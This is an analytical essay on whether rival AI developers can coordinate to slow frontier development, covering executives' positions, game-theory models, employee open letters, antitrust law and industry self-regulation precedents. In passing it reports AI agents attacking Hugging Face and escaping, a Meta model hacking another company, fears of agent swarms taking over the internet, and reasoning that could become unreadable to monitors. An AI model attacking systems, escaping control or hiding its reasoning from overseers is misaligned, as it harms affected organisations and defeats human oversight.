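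In September, three days after Amodei's essay, Zuckerberg wrote that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* quotes his prediction that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". He argued that people won't use agents that ignore their instructions, and that a company whose AI causes harm can face large legal claims. If he is right, developers have no collective action problem to solve.

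Zuckerberg's best evidence is that Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer. He pointed out that Meta did so without first asking its rivals to do the same, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). The delay shows that a firm can take some precautions on its own. But customers would quickly notice faults in an agent that sends emails and makes purchases. Customers and courts give a firm much less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe, the kind of harm that Amodei wants time to prevent.

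### Do beliefs follow commercial position?

Each leader's view suits his company. Zuckerberg wants everyone to have access to superintelligence, and Meta pays for its computing power mainly with advertising, which earns more when more people use its products. PPC Land counted 23 mentions of the "balance of power" in his essay and none of advertising. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to nearly all these developers, argues that a slowdown is less necessary because safety is an engineering problem. Zuckerberg said he agreed, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

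Calls for caution can be profitable too, because a joint slowdown tends to keep the leading firm ahead. According to Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said the public should be deeply suspicious of AI companies that ask for both new rules and exemptions from antitrust law. He named no company, but Anthropic had asked for permission to work with rivals to slow some kinds of development.

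Commercial position can't fully explain the disagreement, however. Neither Meta nor Musk's company was in the lead in September 2026, yet Musk backed Amodei's proposal and Zuckerberg opposed it. The two men had already quarrelled about AI in 2017, when Zuckerberg called doomsday predictions "pretty irresponsible" and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, nearly five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

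Leaders' policies seem to change more easily than their beliefs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, told it two years later that requiring approval before release would be disastrous, and backed Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026. He has called advanced AI dangerous throughout. A rival predicting OpenAI's behavior should give more weight to the company's current circumstances than to Altman's opinion of the risk.

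### Did the incidents of 2026 narrow the gap?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but limited accident, will not slow a race by itself. Firms may conclude that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, but in the model this doesn't affect their choice between leading and following. If each firm thinks it is the safest, a warning shot speeds up the race by raising the saviour premium.

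After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI instead slowed down several times. The prediction may have failed partly because the accident was OpenAI's own. It gave OpenAI reason to doubt that its systems were safer than its rivals', and this doubt reduces the premium. Other firms had similar reasons for doubt. Anthropic had security failures during the year, and a Meta model hacked another company in early August.

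Zuckerberg's position hardly moved. He published his essay days after the Meta incident (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that he was redefining AI safety as a question of who has power, just as evidence was growing that developers might lose control of their systems. The incidents therefore seem to have brought OpenAI closer to Anthropic on what to do and left Meta where it was. It is harder to tell whether they changed anyone's estimate of the risk, because the leaders' statements in August and September gave no new probabilities.

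### Tests and triggers agreed in advance

Firms don't have to agree about the risk today if they can agree on what evidence would change their minds. Suppose the optimist and the cautious firm accept a test that a dangerous system fails 80% of the time and a safe one fails 10% of the time. Bayes' rule gives these estimates of the chance of losing control:

| | Before the test | After a failure | After a pass |
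|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 5% | 30% | 1% |
| Cautious firm | 20% | 67% | 5% |

A failure widens the gap between the two firms' risk estimates from 15 percentage points to 37. But it also leaves both estimates above 10%, the level above which each firm would rather hold back if the other does. The firms can then cooperate even if they never agree on the size of the risk.

A trigger is a promise, made before anyone knows the result, that all the firms will stop if the test fails. In this example, the optimist expects to lose nothing by signing. It thinks it has an 86% chance of passing, and after a failure it would want a joint stop anyway. The promise is still useful because, after a failure, the optimist will stop only if it is at least 26% sure that its rival will too.

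The firms have to accept the test before they see the result. If the optimist thought that dangerous systems failed only twice as often as safe ones, a failed test would raise its estimate to 9.5%, and it would want to keep developing. Firms that disagree about the danger will probably also disagree about which tests reveal it, so choosing the test may be the hardest part of the negotiation.

Frontier developers already have triggers, but they don't share a common one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, now Z.ai. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so one that is optimistic about the risk can set them high. Companies can also revise them later, as Anthropic did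 with its promise to pause. A common trigger would need the same test, the same threshold and a judge that none of the firms controls.

### Terms that suit firms that still disagree

A penalty for causing a disaster has little effect on a firm that doesn't expect one. A fine of 100 has an expected cost of 20 for a firm that puts the risk at 20%, but only 5 for one that puts it at 5%. A penalty for something anyone can observe works on both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests that a developer deposit money before deploying AGI and lose it if it deploys without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. (The paper's formula charges the penalty only if the system fails, which would make it much weaker against an optimist.)

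A cautious firm could also pay an optimist to slow down. With hazard estimates of 0.3 for the optimist and 1.2 for the cautious firm, joint pacing is worth 0.4 to each. Joint racing is worth 0.435 to the optimist but only 0.313 to the cautious firm. If the cautious firm handed over an eighth of its profits for as long as both paced, the optimist would get 0.45 and the cautious firm 0.35, so each, by its own estimate, would do better than under joint racing. But such payments give every firm a reason to pretend it sees no danger.

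A simpler approach would be to find measures that the firms already want for different reasons. Zuckerberg rejects a joint slowdown but wants more independent evaluators (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He also says that Meta has committed most of its computing power to serving people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and that other laboratories could do the same. In Gan's model, racing firms spend half their computing power on capability research. If every firm promised to keep that share well below half, and evaluators checked that they did, the race would slow. Amodei could agree to this to gain time for safety research, and Zuckerberg because he thinks the computing power should go to users.

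## Can researchers hold their firms to shared norms?

Seven weeks before Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed an open letter asking the US government to help make one possible. Researchers at rival developers read the same papers and often change employers, so they may agree on standards even when their chief executives don't. Their employers also need at least some of these researchers to train new models.

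### How scientists helped to protect the ozone layer

In *Introduction* (1992), an essay on how experts influence policy, the political scientist Peter Haas defines an "epistemic community" as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. This distinguishes it from a profession, whose members share methods but not always values, and from an interest group, whose members may understand causes differently despite sharing values. Haas argues that the experts would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, but an interest group would not.

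One of Haas's cases is the ozone layer. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that blocks harmful sunlight. In 1985 British scientists reported large losses over Antarctica. Governments agreed in Montreal two years later to cut CFCs, and in 1990 to ban them.

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas gives much of the credit for the ban to atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who supplied governments and manufacturers with evidence and helped them write their policies. Most importantly, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, and other governments and firms then had to adjust.

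But DuPont had other reasons to change its mind. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's money in the air* that the company's economic interests shaped the rules, along with the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international agreement offered DuPont and a few other producers a better market for substitutes. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) also describes chemical firms that opposed a binding treaty, then supported it, and then raced to sell the substitutes.

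AI researchers had a comparable shock in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but they have no substitute product to offer. DuPont could sell a different chemical, while an AI developer that slows down has nothing new to sell in place of a better model.

### The letter of July 2026

The letter that Zhao signed, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories write that AI could create a much better future but that this is not guaranteed. They say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society may need to buy time, they argue, but every company and country is under pressure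 not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Soon after the launch, an observer whom Mowshowitz quotes compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

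| Employer | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, and Google's seems to divide signatures from the whole company by the staff of DeepMind alone. Another 62 of the first signatories worked at Meta. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceXAI was missing.

Anthropic supported the letter, and Amodei signed it. OpenAI said the world might one day need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

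The letter is poor evidence that employees can change a reluctant employer's position. Anthropic had called in June for a way to coordinate a pause, and the signatories asked Washington, rather than their own companies, to act. Haas warns that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they already want. The other chief executives' reactions had little to do with who at their firms had signed. Zuckerberg opposed a joint slowdown even though his chief scientist had signed. None of Musk's staff had signed, but he backed Amodei's call for pacing.

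The letter may have done more to inform the researchers themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher at Google who privately favours a slowdown may not know whether anyone at OpenAI agrees, but with a public list of names, researchers at both firms can see who has signed.

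Google and OpenAI employees had used the same idea earlier in 2026, when the US Department of War was pressing developers to drop limits on military uses of AI. They wrote that the department was trying to make each company fear that another would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", they argued, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

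Readers learn less from a signature when the wording is vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, complained that the "emerging risks" in "Pacing the Frontier" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and let more people sign. Both seem right. More than a thousand people could agree on the text partly because it doesn't commit them to any view about when a firm should stop.

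### How much do the researchers agree on?

Seventy of the first signatories added public comments, which give a rough idea of how well they meet Haas's four conditions:

| Condition | Common ground | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Values | People should stay in control of AI | How to slow down without putting power in a few hands |
| Causes | Competition pushes developers to take risks | Whether rivalry between firms or with China is the greater danger |
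| Evidence | Developers should measure dangerous capabilities | Which result should make a developer stop |
| Policy | Governments should prepare a way to slow AI | Whether and when to use it |

Evidence is the weakest of the four. Scientists could measure the ozone layer, but they have no way to measure how close an AI system is to escaping control. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google writes that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. *Coordinated Pausing* cites an earlier survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. That agreement may not last once someone has to specify which capabilities are dangerous enough to require a pause.

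Haas treats economists as a profession, but says that a school of economists with its own policy aims, such as the Keynesians, may be an epistemic community. By the same reasoning, AI safety researchers probably come close to being one, while AI developers' staff as a whole do not. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" as computer scientists, but they also include recruiters and sales staff. Demortain (2017) doubts that epistemic communities are usually cohesive groups that change policy, and calls the term a label for "loose sets of experts", a description that fits these signatories well.

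### Joint papers and refusals to work

Researchers can also set standards by publishing together. In July 2025 about 40 of them, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check it for signs of bad intentions. The researchers warned that new training methods could make this reasoning unreadable. They asked developers to measure how easy the reasoning is to monitor and to consider this when training and releasing models. In September 2026 staff of rival firms also co-wrote a paper on a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

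A joint paper gives rival firms a common standard to adopt. But if a developer finds that unreadable reasoning makes its models much better, the other researchers who signed the paper have no way to stop the developer from using it.

Employers lose more when staff refuse to work. In 2018 nine Google engineers declined to build a security feature needed for sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed it. Thousands of their colleagues protested against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let that contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. The employees had changed the company's policy for almost seven years but gained no power to keep the change in place.

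The effect of a refusal depends on how many researchers join it. Suppose a training run needs 200 specialists and the developer can replace 30 of them without delay. One who refuses alone may lose a job and achieve nothing, but 31 who refuse together delay the run. The specialists are in an assurance game of their own, and a public letter helps because it shows each of them how many others might join. A successful refusal at one firm would still leave its rivals free to continue, unless their staff refused too.

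The largest employee revolt at a frontier developer aimed to reinstate its chief executive. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The staff had the power to overrule the board, but many of them were also about to sell shares at a high price, and losing Altman put that sale at risk. In a safety protest, employees would have to act against their financial interests.

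### Leaving, and speaking out

A researcher who resigns gives up influence within the company but can gain a public audience. Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" while at Anthropic, then quit in early September and warned that AI could kill all humans. Berkowitz reports that members of Congress were begging the House Speaker that week to keep them in session to deal with AI. Coxon's warning was only one of several reasons for the alarm, since an election was less than two months away and the Hugging Face attack was still in the news.

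Some researchers who leave a firm join a competitor. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. Such moves carry ideas between firms. They also give a developer that wants to keep its best researchers some reason to take safety seriously.

Departures can also weaken restraint where it is most needed. Suppose that two developers each employ 20 specialists who would refuse to work on a dangerous training run, and that delaying a run takes 31 refusals. If all 20 leave the less careful developer for the other, the less careful developer has none left, while the more careful one has 40, enough to delay a run it was less likely to attempt.

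Whistleblowers can be useful even in small numbers, because one person may hold the evidence. In 2024 The Hill reported on a letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous. The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. The same year, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators.

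A whistleblower's report has more effect when someone can act on it, for example by fining the firm. Without a fine, the firm would risk only its reputation. Suppose a firm saves $10 million by secretly breaking a safety rule and faces a $50 million fine if a regulator finds out. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine is $5 million, so the firm gains by cheating. If whistleblowers raise the chance to 30%, the expected fine is $15 million, which is more than the firm saves.

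### What keeps employees quiet

Employees who fall out with their company can lose some of the value of their shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but an employee who simply thinks the company is moving too fast may have no violation to report.

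Almost a quarter of the first signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" hid their names, even though two of the largest employers endorsed it. Some may have only wanted to avoid publicity, but others probably worried about managers or future employers. Presumably, fewer people would sign a letter that criticised their own company.

Employees' views also depend on who chooses to work at a company. People who think nobody should build advanced AI seldom apply to frontier developers, and people who worry about safety may prefer Anthropic. That could explain part of the gap in signing rates between Anthropic and Google, though Anthropic's staff had also seen their chief executive sign. Agreement inside a company is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among experts who reached their views separately.

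Researchers who want more caution don't all want the same policy, so a chief executive who dislikes one proposal can usually find respected researchers who prefer another. Days before "Pacing the Frontier", several developers championed open-weight models in a joint statement that Anthropic did not sign, according to Willison. A 2025 letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, described in the AI Safety Newsletter, attracted more than 50,000 signatures.

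Even if AI researchers were united, they would have few ways to punish an employer. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, which gives doctors a reason to refuse improper orders and hospitals a reason not to give them. AI researchers don't need a licence, and no professional body can stop a developer from training a model.

### Who can enforce a norm?

Biologists once paused some experiments worldwide without such a body. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain work with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the risks. Scientists everywhere complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and concluded, though not unanimously, that the work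 should resume under strict guidelines.

The Asilomar principles spread at first because scientists accepted them. They became enforceable when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made them binding on the research it funded. According to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, the NIH could withhold money from a university that ignored the principles, but it had no such power over private companies, whose thinking the guidelines only influenced.

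The biologists also had self-interested reasons for caution. Berg recalled that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", according to *Trust in Science*. As with DuPont, the threat of regulation made voluntary limits more attractive. The pause also lasted only about seven months and covered only certain experiments, so each laboratory gave up relatively little.

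Norms have spread among AI developers, but researchers cannot enforce them. Rival firms have published safety policies, tested one another's models and begun to admit outside evaluators. Their staff helped develop and promote many of these practices, but each company still decides how far to follow them. Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause, and Google could withdraw its promise about weapons, without the consent of the researchers who had supported those promises.

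Frontier developers raise their own money, so no public funder can set conditions for them as the NIH did for universities. The US government has other ways to stop them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls. Officials could use such powers to enforce a standard that researchers had agreed on, but Fortune reports that the restrictions that summer had few rules and little transparency.

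## Could an agreement between rivals be lawful and last?

Researchers can't stop a firm from training a model, but rival firms could agree on limits among themselves. Amodei (2026) proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

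His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits outside evaluators with access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, which it can take without its rivals' consent. The second step addresses the collective action problem directly. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the limits could apply to the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Developers could also agree on checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software at a certain success rate, it would have to pass certain alignment tests before its developer went further.

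### What the chief executives agreed to

Three rival leaders endorsed the essay that day but promised much less than it proposed. Altman agreed to admit embedded evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but promised nothing, and neither did Hassabis.

Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public is a different policy from Amodei's, because a model used only inside a firm can still escape or help build its successor.

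A binding arrangement would need a limit, a way to measure it, someone to judge compliance and a penalty for breaking it. The replies contained none of these. Writing them into a contract would not be enough, since American courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that violate antitrust law. If Anthropic and OpenAI made an illegal agreement to slow down and OpenAI broke it, Anthropic could not sue to enforce it.

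### When slowing down together is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat others, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal "per se", without weighing benefits and harm. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output. If it did, the court would be unlikely to uphold the agreement because of its safety motive.

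The Supreme Court has rejected a similar safety argument. A society of engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. In 1978 the Court ruled that a group cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition is dangerous. The case for pacing closely resembles the engineers' argument, since it also starts from the claim that competition makes firms neglect safety. Developers would have a better defence if their limits were a necessary part of a joint testing programme, because a court would then be more likely to apply the rule of reason.

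The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to research ventures that qualify, and partners who notify the government risk paying only actual damages instead of triple damages. But the Act excludes most promises to restrict a partner's other research, and an agreement to slow down is such a promise. A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organisations that write technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in them.

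A firm that slows down alone does not violate section 1, because it has made no agreement. It may also copy a rival's restraint if it decides to do so independently. Two firms could therefore lawfully follow the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which each sets its speed by looking at both firms' positions. Talking about the strategy creates legal risk. A public offer to slow down if others do the same may help rivals trust one another, but a plaintiff can present it as one side of an illegal agreement.

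*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which all developers pause when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The antitrust rules above suggest how risky each would be:

| Why the other developers pause | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Each responds to public pressure | Lawful if each decides for itself |
| They agreed in advance to pause | Risky, because they have agreed to limit output |
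| They agreed to follow a shared auditor's tests | Still an agreement, but easier to defend as a safety programme |
| The law requires it | Little risk, because the government sets the limit |

### The class action of 18 September

Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the firms illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide, and they seek triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement.

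Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and they cite the July letter by AI researchers as an early sign of coordination. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't claim the safety concerns are fake, and don't object to a firm slowing down by itself or asking Congress for rules.

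The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement looks weak. Musk's three words didn't specify a pace, and OpenAI had its own reasons to pause training after its agents escaped. But the firms had been talking privately for several weeks, and the plaintiffs may learn what they discussed if the case goes ahead.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). In November the judge refused to separate it, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the firms had agreed to anything or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

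Even a weak case can discourage cooperation. Suppose a slowdown costs 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for six months. The damages would be $120 million, tripled to $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the firms. In the earlier assurance game, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* were 4, 0, 3 and 2, an expected legal cost of 0.5 for slowing down together lowers *a* to 3.5 and raises the trust threshold from 67% to 80%. An expected cost above 1 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

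### Do the firms need a waiver?

Amodei wrote that the government did not need to join the firms' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request as proof that the firms knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead anyway.

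Amodei and Altman may have been talking about different things. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the firms' talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow down. Rivals can probably warn each other about a flaw without a waiver, but agreeing to limit the pace of development is much riskier.

Most antitrust officials, past and present, see no need for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that the law already allows genuine work on safety. Senator Josh Hawley, a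 Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour legislation so that fear of antitrust law doesn't deter legitimate cooperation. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable reported that supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its version of the bill by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The firms still had no waiver at the start of December. The proposed exemption would not cover a slowdown, because it applies only to sharing information.

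The Justice Department was considering new guidance, perhaps modelled on a 2014 statement about sharing information on cyberattacks. The guidance would describe conduct the department is unlikely to prosecute, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Informal approval from the White House would not protect the firms either. In the 1930s, oil companies bought surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that such approval gave them no immunity.

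A law that set the limit itself would avoid most of these difficulties. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises five rules for such a law that Amodei proposed on 30 November. They include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a power to block a model's training or use when its safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.

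Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, and keeping it that short makes sense given what a firm risks by slowing down alone. The median model to top Epoch AI's index has stayed there for about seven weeks, so a developer with a typical lead could wait two weeks and stay ahead, but it could not wait 60 days and stay ahead unless its rivals waited too.

Congress may be more willing to act from January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Democrats have not yet decided what to do about these issues, and President Trump, who could veto a bill, has rejected new rules.

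### Why nuclear operators policed one another

Until Congress acts, the industry has to rely on self-regulation. Two American industries tried this after disasters, with different results.

Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' belief that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. INPO's teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant roughly every two years and grade it. The institute has announced the grades at private meetings of chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

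The average American reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to about one a year by the early 1990s. Rees gives INPO much of the credit, but the government also tightened its own rules during those years, so the institute's contribution is hard to measure.

Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once a regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

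### Why chemical firms did not

The chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in the United States in 1988, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and other hazards. Through the 1990s they mostly assessed their own progress, and the association had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

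Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Some firms apparently joined to improve their reputation but did little to reduce their emissions.

Suppose membership is worth 3 to a firm and following the codes costs 2. A member that ignores the codes keeps all 3 if nobody checks. If the association expels the violators it catches, following the codes pays better than ignoring them only when the chance of being caught is above two thirds. The association therefore needs both inspections and expulsion, and membership has to be worth enough for a firm to fear losing it.

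Later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found more mixed results. Members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants, but the programme seems to have cut accidents by more than half. An explosion can destroy a firm's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. Self-regulation without penalties may therefore work for accidents that harm the firm itself but fail for harms that fall mainly on others.

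### What the AI industry has built so far

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is the broadest arrangement among American AI firms. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also discussing an industry standards body. Altman told employees that creating it should not depend on the US government taking the lead, according to Business Today.

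| | Monitoring | Penalties | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Regular inspections by INPO and other operators | Peer pressure, higher premiums, a regulator that can close plants | All US nuclear operators |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Mostly self-assessment | None set out in advance | Members of the trade association |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors or evaluators | None in law | Six US companies |
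| Planned AI standards body | Not announced | Not announced | Three developers in talks |

The Accord provides for better monitoring than Responsible Care did in the 1990s, particularly at firms that have also let in embedded evaluators, but it is just as weak on penalties. Courts might impose some. Schildkraut (2026), in *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care*, suggests that the Accord could affect what counts as reasonable care. Someone harmed by an AI system could then argue that a developer was negligent because it ignored practices its whole industry had accepted.

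Antitrust law also limits what a standards body could do to a cheat. If its members jointly refused to deal with a rival, or shut it out of something it needed in order to compete, the rival could sue them for an illegal boycott. Penalties would be safer if someone else imposed them. For example, an insurer could charge a developer more for failing the body's inspections, or a government department could refuse to buy from it. Altman's wish to start without the government is understandable given Trump's hostility, but Peach Bottom suggests that the body would eventually need a regulator behind it.

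INPO also had two advantages that AI developers lack. Most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions at regulated prices, so they could share their problems without losing customers to one another. Safer plants also made more money. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, partly because they broke down less often. The operators gave up little by following INPO's standards, whereas an AI developer that agrees to a slower pace may lose sales.

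### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Critics suspect the leading firms want a slowdown to preserve their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Some smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

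A limit on the rate of progress protects the leading AI firm, while a ceiling on capability restrains it more than its rivals. Suppose the leader's models score 100 on some measure of capability and a challenger's score 80. If neither firm may gain more than 10 points a year, the challenger cannot catch up as long as the leader gains the full 10. If instead neither may go above 110 until safety research has advanced, the leader can gain only 10 points, while the challenger can gain 30 and draw level.

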